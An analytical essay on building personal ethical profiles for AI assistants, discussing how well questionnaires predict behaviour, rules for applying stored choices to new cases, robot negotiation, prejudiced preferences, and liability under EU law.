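People may give a true reason for a decision and still misjudge how much it counted. At the end of the fifth session, Keswani and colleagues asked participants who had completed all five to score each of the eight features for its influence on their decisions, to rank the features and, if they wished, to describe their strategy in words. They then compared these reports with each feature's importance in a model fitted to that person's choices.

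On the scores, people with steadier answers matched their fitted models less closely than people with less steady answers, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The steadier group relied on only a few features but reported that more mattered. The groups did not differ significantly on the rankings or the written descriptions. These comparisons only show which group was further from its fitted models, so they don't establish how well people know their own weights in general.

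A mismatch can also occur when the person has made no mistake. Suppose Marta decides by need and uses waiting time only to break ties. She would be right to list both, but a model fitted to her choices might give waiting time almost no importance because it rarely affected them. Asking her to score every consideration would make this mismatch worse, since a scale from 1 to 5 can't express "only as a tie-breaker".

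Other studies suggest that people have partial knowledge of their weights. When Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted participants' moral choices, the participants' corrections improved the predictions, which would be unlikely if people knew nothing about what influenced their choices. People interviewed about kidney decisions could rank the features by importance but could not say how much each one counted.

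For ratings, this favours asking people which consideration mattered most and which came next, and using a model to estimate how much each one mattered. It also means that mentioning a consideration in free text is evidence that it played some part, but weak evidence of how large a part.

A designer can also test a stated reason as a prediction. If Marta says she gave up her slot because the man was in a wheelchair, she should be less willing to give it up to someone who doesn't use one. A later scenario can change that one fact and keep the rest. If her answer stays the same, his disability probably didn't decide it, or another reason was enough by itself. This test takes one more question per reason and doesn't require her to have special insight into her own mind.

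### Whether people act as they say

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, put students at Ghent University in front of two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that when a 20-second timer ran out, the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. Another group of students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

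| | Students | Would not or did not press the button |
|---|---|---|
| Read a description | 83 | 34% |
| Stood in front of the cages | 192 | 16% |

Both groups had also judged ten hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Approval of sacrifice in those dilemmas predicted what students said about the imagined mice, but didn't reliably predict what they did with the real ones. Measures of empathy, psychopathy and other traits didn't predict their behaviour either. Students who had approved of sacrifice did report less doubt and discomfort about the real decision, and those of them who pressed the button did so sooner.

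The setup was convincing enough to take seriously. The students rated their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7 on average, and only 12 were certain that no shock would follow. But the average student thought the shocks were slightly more likely to be fake than real, which may have made pressing the button easier. Bostyn and colleagues found the same results when they excluded the most sceptical students.

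In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets answered several published replies to their study. Evans and Brandt had pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in the other don't establish that the links differ, and they found no significant difference when they tested for one directly. Bostyn and Roets accepted this and added that their study was far too small for that test. Plunkett and Greene found a marginal link with real behaviour when they combined two of the ratings into one score. They also objected that researchers designed these dilemmas to study how moral thinking works, not to measure differences between people.

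Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, noted that their studies had already compared imagined and real decisions. Bostyn and Roets replied that those studies involved withholding a benefit, such as a donated meal, rather than harming a victim in the room.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about ethical profiles, because the students who faced the real mice had answered questions beforehand about people in quite different emergencies, not about what they would do with the mice. The results therefore show that a person's general leaning is a poor guide to a particular act, the same weakness that led Exosoul to give up character traits. A closer test of the scenario method would ask people what they would do in a specific situation and later put them in it.

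Later work with human victims was more encouraging, as answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants could allow two people working with the experimenters to receive a painful shock, or shock a third person instead. An earlier version, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, reports 438 participants and describes the harm as minor but real.

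Each participant in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* faced the decision twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to spread the shocks fairly. A test of stability would have counted these people as inconsistent, although many were applying a steady principle across both decisions. Marta may likewise keep her second slot because she gave up the first. A program should check whether anything relevant has happened since the previous answer before it treats a changed answer as noise.

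None of these experiments resembles swapping an appointment, and dilemmas in which somebody must suffer may be a poor guide to small favours. A study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, which Bostyn and colleagues cite, comes closer because it set participants' own interests against someone else's. People were more willing to harm others for money when the money and the harm were real than when they were imagined. If everyday decisions follow the same pattern, people will overstate in a questionnaire how much they would give up for strangers, because they don't have to give up anything to say so.

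### When a profile should follow words over deeds

Suppose Marta's answers favour offering her slot to someone in greater need, but when she handles her own appointments she nearly always keeps it. Her assistant has to follow either her answers or her behaviour. Soft ethics concerns what she thinks ought to be done, so her behaviour is evidence of her ethics but doesn't define them. The strength of that evidence depends on why she acts differently from what she said.

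She may be in a hurry, or may not notice who else is waiting. Neither problem applies to software, and in that case following her stated view would help her act as she wants to, much as a standing order helps people save money they would otherwise spend.

Or she may have answered without picturing what a late appointment would do to her working day. Her behaviour then reflects information that the scenario left out, so it is the better guide. She may also have given an answer she didn't believe because she wanted to look generous. Bostyn and colleagues suggest both kinds of explanation for their own results, that people misjudge an unfamiliar situation or show off their virtue, but they didn't test either. Their students also show that a gap between what people say and what they do needn't be a moral failure. Those who pressed the button did what many others had said they wouldn't do, but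 if the shocks had been real, four fewer mice would have suffered.

An assistant that follows its user's stated ideals also spends the user's time and money. The scenario should therefore state what Marta would lose ("you would get to work two hours late"), and researchers should ask whether she wants software to act on her answer. It also helps to ask her after the event whether she regrets her choice. If she kept her slot and regrets it, her stated view probably still holds, but if she is content, the profile should change.

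### A minimal test plan

A designer can cover the main risks without ten sessions or an electroshock machine.

1. **Repeat some questions.** About two weeks after the questionnaire, the program asks four of the scenarios again, at least two of them close calls, with the order of the options reversed. If Marta changes an answer, it asks whether anything has happened to change her mind. If nothing has, it records a leaning and consults her when a similar case comes up. Where the right choice is obvious to her, asking once is enough. Boerstler and colleagues add that one asking may also do where little is at stake, such as a choice between a candy bar and a piece of fruit.
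2. **Hold some scenarios back.** Before fitting the profile, the program sets aside five answers at random and then tries to predict them. Five answers are too few to judge one person's profile, since a coin would get at least four right 19% of the time. A pilot with 100 users would give 500 predictions, enough to measure the method's accuracy to within about 4 points, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to go together. The designer should compare that accuracy with two alternatives, predicting the most common answer for everyone and repeating the person's own earlier answer. Some of the held-out scenarios should remove the reason a person gave, to see whether the choice changes with it.
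3. **Check with the person.** Marta answers a few questions afresh before she sees what the program has recorded, and then corrects any differences. She also says which of her answers she wants the assistant to act on. After each of its first few decisions, it asks whether she would have wanted that outcome. If she objects much more often than she changed her own answers in the repeated questions, the profile or the scenarios behind it have probably missed something that matters to her.

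## Choosing an action in a new situation

A profile that passes every test in that plan can still lack answers to most of the decisions an assistant will face. Marta's assistant therefore needs a rule for deciding which of her earlier answers, if any, applies to the man in the wheelchair. Researchers have proposed several such rules but have done little to test them on people.

### Sixteen categories

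Donati and colleagues (2024) propose applying a person's answer to every scenario in which the same combination of the four considerations is at stake, which gives sixteen categories. In the post office scenario, only the effects on others are at stake. If Marta helps the clerk, her assistant would infer that she would also help in any other scenario in that category.

This rule is easy to compute, and a designer can use pilot ratings to check which considerations a scenario raises. But it doesn't generalize from the post office case to the wheelchair case, because giving up an early appointment affects Marta as well as the man, which puts the two cases in different categories.

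The categories are also very broad. The park with the fruit trees and an empty road at night with a low speed limit both test respect for the law, but many people who would leave the fruit alone would probably speed. If Marta had answered that way, her profile would contain opposite answers in one category, and the 2024 proposal has no rule for choosing between them.

### Rules for reusing a stored choice

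The 2026 model compares situations in more detail. Each stored disposition contains the setting, the menu (the available actions, each represented by its four ratings) and the choice. Donati and colleagues list several ways to use these records and let designers, or users who configure their own assistants, decide which to use.

| Rule | When it applies | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A stored disposition has the same setting and the same menu | Repeats the stored choice |
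| Smaller stored menu | Every action on the stored menu is also on the new one | Repeats the stored choice |
| Larger stored menu | Every new action was on the stored menu, and the chosen one is still available | Repeats the stored choice |
| Nearest setting | Several stored dispositions could apply | Follows the one whose setting differs in the fewest features |
| Nearest menu | Several stored dispositions could apply | Follows the one whose menu has the most similar ratings |
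| Default | No stored disposition applies | Does nothing, or picks an action at random |

An exact match is the safest basis for acting, but it will be rare, because a change in one feature or a one-point difference in one rating prevents it.

Reusing a choice from a larger menu is usually reasonable. Suppose Marta chose to swap when she could also have kept her slot or cancelled it. If cancelling is no longer possible, she presumably still wants to swap, since she had already rejected cancelling.

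Applying her choice from a smaller menu to a larger one is riskier, because the new option may be better than any she has considered. Suppose she chose swapping over keeping, and the office then opens a second desk where the man can be seen at once. An assistant that repeats her stored choice would give up her morning unnecessarily.

Even the more reasonable rule can fail, because it relies on a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding or removing an option nobody picks doesn't change how a person ranks the others. Donati and colleagues warn against assuming this too early, because of menu effects like the one with the apple, the peach and the pear. Marta might show a similar effect when she buys a train ticket. Offered a carbon contribution of 0, 2 or 10 euros, she might pick 2 as a compromise. On a site that offers only 0 or 2 euros, the same contribution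 is the most generous option, and she might pay nothing. Her assistant would still pay 2 euros if it followed the larger-menu rule.

Doing nothing by default also has consequences. In the wheelchair case, doing nothing means keeping the slot, so an assistant that finds no applicable answer acts as it would for a user who had refused to swap. Choosing at random avoids that bias, but few users would want an assistant to make such decisions by chance.

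Donati and colleagues hope that software will eventually learn the rule by itself. They plan to use inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules consistent with a set of examples. Each stored disposition would serve as one example, so one person's questionnaire would supply at most thirteen.

### The wheelchair case in numbers

Donati and colleagues illustrate the whole process with the wheelchair example. The assistant has a stored disposition from a similar setting, where the user preferred one action to another. Swapping resembles the action the user chose, and keeping the slot resembles the one they rejected, so the assistant swaps.

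The illustration matches each new action to the stored action it most resembles, a step that none of the listed rules provides. Those rules reuse a choice only if the chosen action, with the same four ratings, is on the new menu. The illustration also gives no ratings for the stored actions and doesn't specify how similar two actions must be to match.

The paper's ratings for other actions make it possible to try this step. The table uses the same measure as the consistency check, the Jaccard-Ruzicka index, on which 1 means identical. These calculations are not in the paper.

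| Stored action | Similarity to swapping | Similarity to keeping the slot |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fruit | 14/19 = 0.74 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Take the fruit | 9/17 = 0.53 | 8/13 = 0.62 |
| Help the clerk | 11/18 = 0.61 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

The fruit scenario gives a clear result, with the assistant offering the appointment slot on behalf of someone who left the fruit and keeping it on behalf of someone who took it. But it's hard to see why the answer about fruit should decide what happens to the appointment. A person who leaves the fruit because it belongs to somebody else might equally think that an appointment belongs to whoever booked it. The scenarios match because the designer rated both leaving the fruit and swapping the appointment highly for effects on others and social norms. Limiting how different the settings can be would rule out this match.

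The post office is a more natural source because somebody needs help in both cases. Using it, the assistant would swap, but only by a margin of about 0.01. If the designer rated helping the clerk 3 for social norms instead of 4, the similarity between helping the clerk and swapping would fall to 0.56, while the similarity between helping the clerk and keeping the slot would rise to 0.64, so the assistant would keep Marta's slot on the basis of her having helped the clerk.

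### When two stored answers conflict

Marta would let a stranger who is ill go ahead of her, but not one who is merely late. Suppose these answers come from scenarios in a bakery and a registry office, and her options in both were to give way or keep her place. If the designer encodes swapping as giving way, both answers could apply to the wheelchair case, and they conflict. The assistant then has to compare the settings. Donati and colleagues suggest using Hamming distance, the number of features on which two descriptions differ.

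| Feature | Ill stranger, bakery | Late stranger, registry office | Man in a wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other person is ill or disabled | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyone has a booked time | No | Yes | Yes |
| The place is a public office | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marta is due at work afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Marta's choice** | Gave way | Kept her place | |
| **Differences from the new case** | 2 | 1 | |

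The registry office case is closer to the new case, so the assistant keeps the slot. But the two cases differ only in the other person's need, which Marta had said mattered a lot to her.

The result also depends on how finely the designer divides each topic. Suppose the designer replaces the first line with three: the other person has a health condition, finds waiting painful, and can't easily come back another day. If all three are true of the ill stranger and the man in the wheelchair, and none is true of the late stranger, the registry office then differs in three features and the bakery still in two, so the assistant offers the swap, although nothing about Marta or the man has changed.

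Hamming distance gives irrelevant features the same weight as important ones. Donati and colleagues introduce this case by describing the man in the wheelchair as tattooed, and if a designer lists tattoos as a feature, they count as much as the wheelchair. Missing features are also a difficulty, because the model allows incomplete descriptions and a designer has to decide whether an unlisted feature counts as false.

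Weighting the features would help. Marta's stated reasons are an obvious source of weights, but the program discards her ratings after the consistency check, so a designer would have to change it to keep them. For settings with a more complex structure, Donati and colleagues mention structure-mapping engines, which are programs that search for analogies by matching the relations between things. Such a program could match "someone needs what Marta has" across a bakery and a registry office if someone had described both settings in those terms.

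### Who describes the new situation

A questionnaire's designer can spend days encoding each scenario, but when the man in the wheelchair appears in the booking system, software has to list the features and rate the actions within seconds. The software also needs background knowledge, such as that a person in a wheelchair has a physical impairment or that a fence is a form of access control.

Language models are the obvious candidates. In *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE*, Migliarini, Memon and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of them as a possible component of Exosoul. The models ranged from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to small ones that run on a laptop. Much stronger models have appeared since. The researchers turned items from or inspired by Exosoul's questionnaire into 30 statements about choices already made, such as "A traveler accepts all cookies when buying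 a flight online." For each, a model had to name the ethical theory that best applied (utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics), judge whether the action was acceptable under that theory, and explain briefly. The models saw no worked examples (a "zero-shot" test).

On average, 73.3% of the models picked the most popular theory for a statement, and 86.7% gave the more popular verdict on acceptability. These figures measure agreement among the models, not accuracy. Three ethicists who had helped write Exosoul's questionnaires answered the same questions.

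| Statement | Most popular theory, models | Most popular theory, ethicists | Acceptable, models | Acceptable, ethicists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone helps a postal clerk hand out queue numbers | Utilitarianism (7 of 16) | Virtue ethics (2 of 3) | 16 of 16 | 3 of 3 |
| Someone donates a little to Wikipedia | Utilitarianism (8 of 16) | Utilitarianism (3 of 3) | 15 of 16 | 2 of 3 |
| Someone hands in a wallet with €1,000 | Deontology (12 of 16) | Deontology (2 of 3) | 16 of 16 | 2 of 3 |

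With 16 models and three theories, at least six models must choose the most popular theory, so the score can't fall below 37.5%. The statement about a freelancer who illegally downloads expensive software scored this minimum, although 15 of the 16 models judged the act unacceptable. Models that agree on a verdict may therefore disagree on the reasons.

Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their study was limited to short statements without context, one wording of the prompt and three theories. They also stress that agreement isn't the same as correctness. When they checked 180 explanations by hand, over 90% fitted the theory the model had named, which shows some internal consistency.

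For Marta's assistant, the larger problem is that the test covered a different task. The assistant needs the features of the setting and the four ratings of each action, and it can't get these from the finding that most models call helping a clerk utilitarian. A majority verdict among models also doesn't show what Marta thinks. A more direct test would give a model the designer's list of features and a new situation, and compare its answers with those of several people. The assistant could also show Marta its description of the situation ("he uses a wheelchair, and you have to be at work by ten") and let her correct it before acting on it.

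Regardless, Migliarini and colleagues usefully propose treating disagreement among models as a sign that a case is ambiguous and that a person should decide.

### When to ask the user

In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, Rémy Chaput developed a more complete method for deciding when to ask. The chapter uses a simulated electricity grid in which each software agent decides how much energy to use. These decisions are judged by four values: environmental sustainability, inclusiveness, affordability and well-being.

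1. During training, the agent tries the available actions about equally often. It learns how well each one serves each value, as a percentage of the best possible score.
2. The user sets a minimum for each value, such as 80% for well-being and 75% for affordability.
3. In each new situation, the agent drops any action that another action equals or beats on every value. If one of the remaining actions meets all the minimums, the agent takes it without asking.
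4. If none does, the agent treats the situation as a dilemma and looks for a context that covers it. A context is a range for every measurement, such as the hour or the current level of comfort, together with the action the user chose there.
5. If no context covers the situation, the agent asks the user to choose an action and to set the ranges within which that choice should hold.

In Marta's case, the values might be the other person's need and her own time, each with a minimum of 60%. Offering the swap might score 90% on his need and 40% on her time, while keeping the slot might score 20% and 100%. Neither option meets both minimums, so the assistant asks her. If his appointment were only ten minutes after hers, swapping might score 90% on both, and the assistant would offer the swap without asking her.

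Chaput arrived at this design after simpler ones failed. Treating every trade-off between values as a dilemma turned every situation into a dilemma, because an action that scored a millionth higher on one value and zero on the rest still counted as a competing option. Automatically grouping similar dilemmas produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 simulation steps, far too many to ask a user about.

When users set the ranges themselves, the number of questions fell to 42 in 10,000 steps, most of them in about the first 50 steps. The agent also removed near-duplicate actions, which reduced the options per question from 8–25 to 2–6.

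Chaput was the only user in this experiment and set the minimums so high that every step counted as a dilemma. The 42 questions therefore come from a demanding case, but their number depends on how wide the ranges were and does not measure how well the agent acted. A user who set every range to its maximum would get a single question. Nobody checked whether Chaput would have agreed with the other 9,958 decisions. The chapter describes three simulated users who could have provided such a check, including one who favours affordability by day and comfort at night, but reports no results for them.

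The method has an advantage over Hamming distance because the person who gave an answer also decides how far it extends. Marta could say that her offer holds for anyone with a health condition, provided she loses less than two hours by swapping. It takes extra work each time, and users need some idea of what the minimums mean. Chaput recommends setting them too high rather than too low, since minimums that are too high lead to unnecessary questions, while minimums that are too low lead to unwanted actions.

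Some questions will also come up at inconvenient times. Chaput suggests that if a dilemma arises at three in the morning, the agent should fall back on a default and add the case to a list for later. This works better for a thermostat setting than for an appointment, which may be gone by morning.

The difficulties with stored dispositions suggest that an assistant should also consult Marta when two of her conflicting answers are about equally distant from the new case, when the action it would choose beats the next best by only 0.01, or when two models describe the situation differently.

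### When two users' systems disagree

The man in the wheelchair may also have an assistant, with its own instructions. *Don't You Agree with My Ethics?*, a 2023 paper by Memon, Scoccia and colleagues, outlines how two such systems might settle a conflict. In its example, two self-driving cars arrive at a hospital, each carrying a passenger with an emergency, and both passengers need the nearest parking space. Each car stores its passenger's ethical principles in order of importance, and the cars exchange offers until one accepts.

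Accepting an offer may require a car to violate some of its passenger's principles, and the paper describes three tactics for choosing which ones. A car can protect the most important principles, violate as few as possible, or give up an important principle only after giving up all the lesser ones. If the cars can't agree, they ignore both profiles and follow the car park's general rules. The paper describes a design but reports no experiment.

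Memon, Filippone and colleagues built a working version for robots, described in *RobEthiChor* (2026). In their main example, robots push passengers in wheelchairs through an airport where the lift holds one wheelchair at a time. Alice has an injured leg, and Bob is elderly and late for his flight. Each has a profile that grades from 1 to 5 how much precedence different kinds of people should get, with separate grades for the airport and the hospital. Alice's airport grades include 2 for elderly people, 3 for injured people, 2 for people travelling with a pet and 5 for people about to miss a flight. Each user also tells the robot which conditions currently apply to them.

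The robots take turns making offers. An offer asks for the lift and discloses one condition of the user, and each later offer adds another. The robot that receives an offer evaluates it with its own user's grades. When the robots are competing for a single thing, the calculation comes down to

$$U = \sum_{c \in D} g(c) - \sum_{c \in S} g(c),$$

where $D$ is the set of conditions the other robot has disclosed, $S$ is the set of conditions of the robot's own user, and $g(c)$ is that user's grade for condition $c$. The robot gives way if $U$ is above zero.

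Bob's robot first discloses that he is elderly, which has a grade of 2 in Alice's profile. Her own conditions, an injury and a fear of flying, add up to 4. The result is 2 − 4 = −2, so her robot refuses and asks for the lift because of her injury. Bob's robot refuses in turn and adds that he is about to miss his flight. By Alice's grades, his conditions now add up to 2 + 5 = 7. The result is 7 − 4 = 3, so her robot lets him go first. Neither robot sees the other user's profile.

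This approach partly avoids the problem of finding a similar stored case. The grades apply to kinds of people, so the robot can add them up for combinations the user never considered. But lower grades can add up to more than a higher one. If Alice's only condition were her injury, her robot would give way to an elderly passenger with a pet (2 + 2 = 4, against 3), although she grades injured people above either group.

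Another odd result occurs when both users are generous. Suppose an injured woman grades elderly people 5 and injured people 2, and an elderly man does the reverse. Each robot would accept the other's first offer, so whichever robot asks first gets the lift. A user who grades their own conditions 5 and everyone else's 1 will win most contests against considerate people, which gives users a reason to exaggerate. Users could also claim conditions they don't have, so a public system would need to verify those claims.

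### What the robot experiments found

Memon and colleagues ran the software on two TurtleBot 4s, small wheeled robots made for research. They invented ten users and ran each of the 45 possible pairs four times in an airport scenario and four times in a hospital scenario.

| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in agreement | 140 of 180 (77.8%) | 132 of 180 (73.3%) |
| Runs that ended without agreement | 40 (22.2%) | 48 (26.7%) |

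A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average and never much more than one second. Much larger tests with random profiles took longer, averaging up to 11.5 seconds when each user had 100 active conditions, but none of the ten invented users had more than eight. Most of the extra time was spent exchanging more offers over the network, and running the negotiation on a separate computer roughly halved it.

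Every pair reached the same result in all four runs of a scenario, so the 180 runs amount to 45 separate cases. For 16 pairs, the hospital and airport results differed. All the results matched those the researchers had worked out by hand from the profiles, which shows that the software follows its rules but not that people would accept the outcomes.

The agreement rates depend entirely on the user profiles, which Memon and colleagues invented rather than elicited from real people. They acknowledge this limitation and plan to address it in later experiments. More selfish profiles would have produced fewer agreements. Agreement is also not always a success, since a robot may give way because its user's profile was badly encoded.

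When the robots fail to agree, they fall back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served. This happened in about a quarter of the contests. Memon and colleagues call the rule hard ethics, but no law requires it for lifts, and personal profiles were meant to improve on this kind of default.

The system handles only two parties. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) applies similar profiles when somebody interrupts a robot during a task, and it too weighs a user's preferences rather than treating them as vetoes.

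### Agents that already read a file of instructions

Memon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing autonomous systems could not take their users' ethical preferences into account. Some agents in use in 2026 can at least read instructions about conduct. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studies agents that load a text file called SOUL.md at the start of each session. The file sets out the agent's personality, tone and limits, and the standard version includes instructions to be careful with emails and public posts but bold when reading and organising.

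Developers of coding agents use a similar file, AGENTS.md. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reports early evidence that some developers write ethical principles into it, and notes that nobody yet knows whether the agents follow them.

Like an ethical profile, such a file is stored and reusable, but somebody writes it directly instead of deriving it from choices in scenarios. A general instruction such as "be considerate" leaves open what to do with an early appointment. To combine the two approaches, a program could turn Marta's answers into a few specific lines, such as "Offer my slot to someone with a health condition if it delays me by less than two hours, and otherwise ask me." A designer could then give the agent that file along with some scenarios Marta has answered but the file doesn't mention, and count how often the agent chooses as she did.

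## Deciding which preferences a system should honour

One question in Exosoul's questionnaire is whether the respondent would take fruit from a private park. Soft ethics covers only what the law permits, and taking somebody else's fruit is normally theft, so a "yes", which 12 people gave in the pilot, falls outside soft ethics. Donati and colleagues point out that many communities accept picking fruit when the gate is open and there is plenty of it, but local acceptance doesn't make it legal. Their program would still store the answer as a tendency to take the fruit, and a law-abiding assistant would have to refuse to act on it.

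They reply that eliciting a preference isn't the same as endorsing it, let alone carrying it out. They expect real systems to have built-in limits that no profile can override. They also see value in dubious answers, which make a profile more realistic and can prompt people to reflect on where their morality departs from shared norms.

This is a good reply as far as the act itself is concerned. But Donati and colleagues' model doesn't include the limits, which they expect other software to provide. In the model, legality matters only as part of the rating for social norms, which is one of four ratings. A designer therefore has to add a filter, and it should remove unlawful actions before the assistant consults the profile. The profile stores only a first choice, so a later filter could reject that choice and leave the assistant without an alternative.

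Even a good filter doesn't stop an unlawful answer from influencing lawful decisions. For example, an assistant might keep its user's early slot because he once said he would take the fruit unlawfully. A designer can avoid this by using such answers only to estimate how much the law matters to the person who gave them, never as precedents for other decisions.

### Preferences that are lawful but prejudiced

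In Donati and colleagues' version of the case, the man in the wheelchair has tattoos. Suppose that Paolo, another user, would offer his slot to anyone who is ill or disabled, except people with tattoos, whom he distrusts. This is probably legal, because discrimination law mainly binds employers, landlords and businesses, and nobody has to give a stranger their appointment. A legal filter would therefore allow Paolo's exception, and a more accurate profile would make his assistant apply it more reliably.

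Software also changes the effects of the prejudice. In person, Paolo might relent when he saw the man struggling with the door, or be too embarrassed to explain himself. His assistant makes the exception every time, and the man never learns that anyone considered making him an offer. If many users share the prejudice, tattooed people wait longer everywhere, although no user has broken a rule. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observe that most technical work considers one person with one agent, and call for serious attention to society as a whole. The queue example needs that wider view because the harm is hard to see in any single user's profile.

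A designer can leave tattoos, accents and ethnicity off the list of features, although names and neighbourhoods can still stand in for some of them. Another check is to ask Paolo whether his assistant may tell the other person why it is keeping the slot. Sharing "he has to be at work by nine" would cause no trouble, but the prospect of sharing "he doesn't like your tattoos" might make him reconsider. This check wouldn't deter anyone who is proud of the prejudice.

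It is harder to decide whether a system should honour some preferences. A woman might give up her slot only for members of her own church. She would call that loyalty, but the people she passes over might see it as discrimination.

### Should the tool be neutral?

Somebody has to decide which features are forbidden. Donati and colleagues compare their tool to a free press and would leave that decision to the law. Alfieri and colleagues likewise want people's preferences respected "whatever they are".

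The best argument for this position is that if the company selling the assistant screens its users' ethics, it regains the power that Exosoul set out to take from it. *AI Act and Individual Rights* (Alfieri, Caroccia and Inverardi, 2022) describes "ethics shopping", in which organisations pick whichever principles justify what they already do. It also cites experiments in which ethics guidelines had no significant influence on software developers' decisions. A company with a veto might well judge preferences objectionable because they cost it money, such as a preference not to be tracked. Similarly, people who think some newspapers are bad still defend a free press because they wouldn't trust a licensing office to close only those.

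Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that a preference does not have authority just because somebody holds it. What people choose is a fact about them, but they can be wrong about what they ought to choose. He gives three reasons not to simply follow the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, and all three also apply to questionnaire answers.

- People want things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, for example.
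- People have preferences about how others should live, and some want to see others fail. Counting these preferences automatically can restrict other people's freedom or happiness.
- People adapt to deprivation. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone with few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. A woman who has always had to give way might say that she would give up every slot, and her assistant would then prolong her disadvantage with her full agreement.

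Better information wouldn't solve the problem. Gabriel follows David Hume in holding that a person can be fully informed, reason well about means and still have cruel ends. Paolo, for example, could learn a great deal about tattooed people and still dislike them as much as before.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Gabriel worries about some people imposing their views on others, and looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than one true morality to install in machines. Donati and colleagues cite him and concede that alignment must include "a critical examination of the moral legitimacy" of what users want. But beyond the legal limits, they don't explain who would carry out this examination.

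It is unclear whether the law is enough to decide which preferences a system should honour. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. The principle doesn't clearly rule out Paolo's exception, because refusing a favour leaves the man no worse off. An objection to Paolo has to rest on some idea of equal treatment, and people disagree about how far that applies to private favours.

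*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks the general question of whether developers should consider only the user or also other people's preferences, goals and well-being. Neutrality is easiest to defend where the user bears nearly all the consequences, as with the temperature of her own flat, and harder to defend where the assistant decides how to treat strangers. For decisions about strangers, a short public list of forbidden grounds seems better than a company's private judgment or no limit. Designers could take the list from discrimination law, which legislators have already debated and courts can interpret. In many countries that list wouldn't include tattoos, so Paolo's exception would be allowed.

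### Who answers for what the profile does

Exosoul's website suggests that responsibility could pass from producers to users, which would address what philosophers call the responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* discusses the views of Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, who hold that when an autonomous system makes a mistake, there may be nobody it is fair to blame.

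Marta contributed little to her assistant's decision, however. She answered a question about a postal clerk, and the rest depended on the designer's ratings and on how other software described the new case. A one-point change in one rating can turn an offer to swap into a refusal. Marta never saw the ratings, so holding her responsible for the refusal would mean blaming her for the designer's guess.

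Marta's share of the responsibility should grow with her control over the assistant, which depends on whether she can read her profile, preview what it will do and undo the result. Her choice to use the assistant and the benefit she gets from it could be a reason to hold her responsible, much as a dog's owner answers for a bite he didn't want, but an owner can train the dog and keep it on a lead.

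| Why the assistant acted wrongly | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Marta approved a specific rule, and the assistant followed it | Marta |
| The designer misjudged what an action meant to her | The designer |
| The software misdescribed the new situation | The producer |
| The assistant stretched an old answer to a very different case | The producer, who could have made it ask first |
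| Marta changed her mind and told nobody | Marta, if the assistant had reminded her to check |

European law doesn't let producers hand over all of their liability. The new Product Liability Directive, as reproduced by Lexaris, treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Member states must enforce the rules by 9 December 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024). No contract can limit or exclude liability towards an injured person (Product Law Perspective, 2026). If a defective care robot hurt a patient, a clause making users answerable for their profiles wouldn't free its maker from liability.

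EUR-Lex's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) covers physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate someone who lost a morning because her assistant gave away her slot. It leaves claims based on contract or fault to national law.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announces a more specific proposal for purchases, a set of 25 model articles that the institute hopes legislators will adopt. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions can be attributed to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). If Marta had approved 3 euros extra for certified coffee and her assistant paid 30, she would have a good case that the purchase should not be attributed to her. Article 6 requires suppliers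 to let consumers confirm or object to transactions, or else opt out entirely.

Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, asked at the webinar whether this is fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. A shop can't tell whether an order reflects the customer's wishes. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission feared that some of the obligations were too rigid and could hold back innovation. Both objections concern how businesses and suppliers should divide the loss, and neither gives much support to making the user bear it.

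Alfieri, Caroccia and Inverardi, two of whom work on Exosoul, are more cautious than the project's website. They propose a "moral agreement" in which users choose the values a system follows, but say it must be combined with rules on liability and accountability.

### Whether delegation protects or weakens moral agency

Alfieri and colleagues worry that increasingly independent systems deprive people of their say over ethical decisions. They argue that an ethical profile keeps the user autonomous because the machine adapts to her choices. *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* similarly treats a person's control over the decisions systems make for her as part of her dignity. This is convincing if the alternative is a booking system that consults nobody. Without an assistant, Marta would never have learned that a man in a wheelchair had a late appointment, so the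 profile gives her influence she wouldn't otherwise have had.

The argument is weaker if the alternative is that Marta decides for herself. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of "moral deskilling", arguing that people develop moral skills through practice and that machines can erode those skills by taking away chances to practise. Donati and colleagues support this worry when they say that people can acquire dispositions through experience. If an assistant handles every queue, Marta no longer practises noticing who needs help and deciding how much helping them is worth to her, and her profile would then describe a habit she has stopped exercising.

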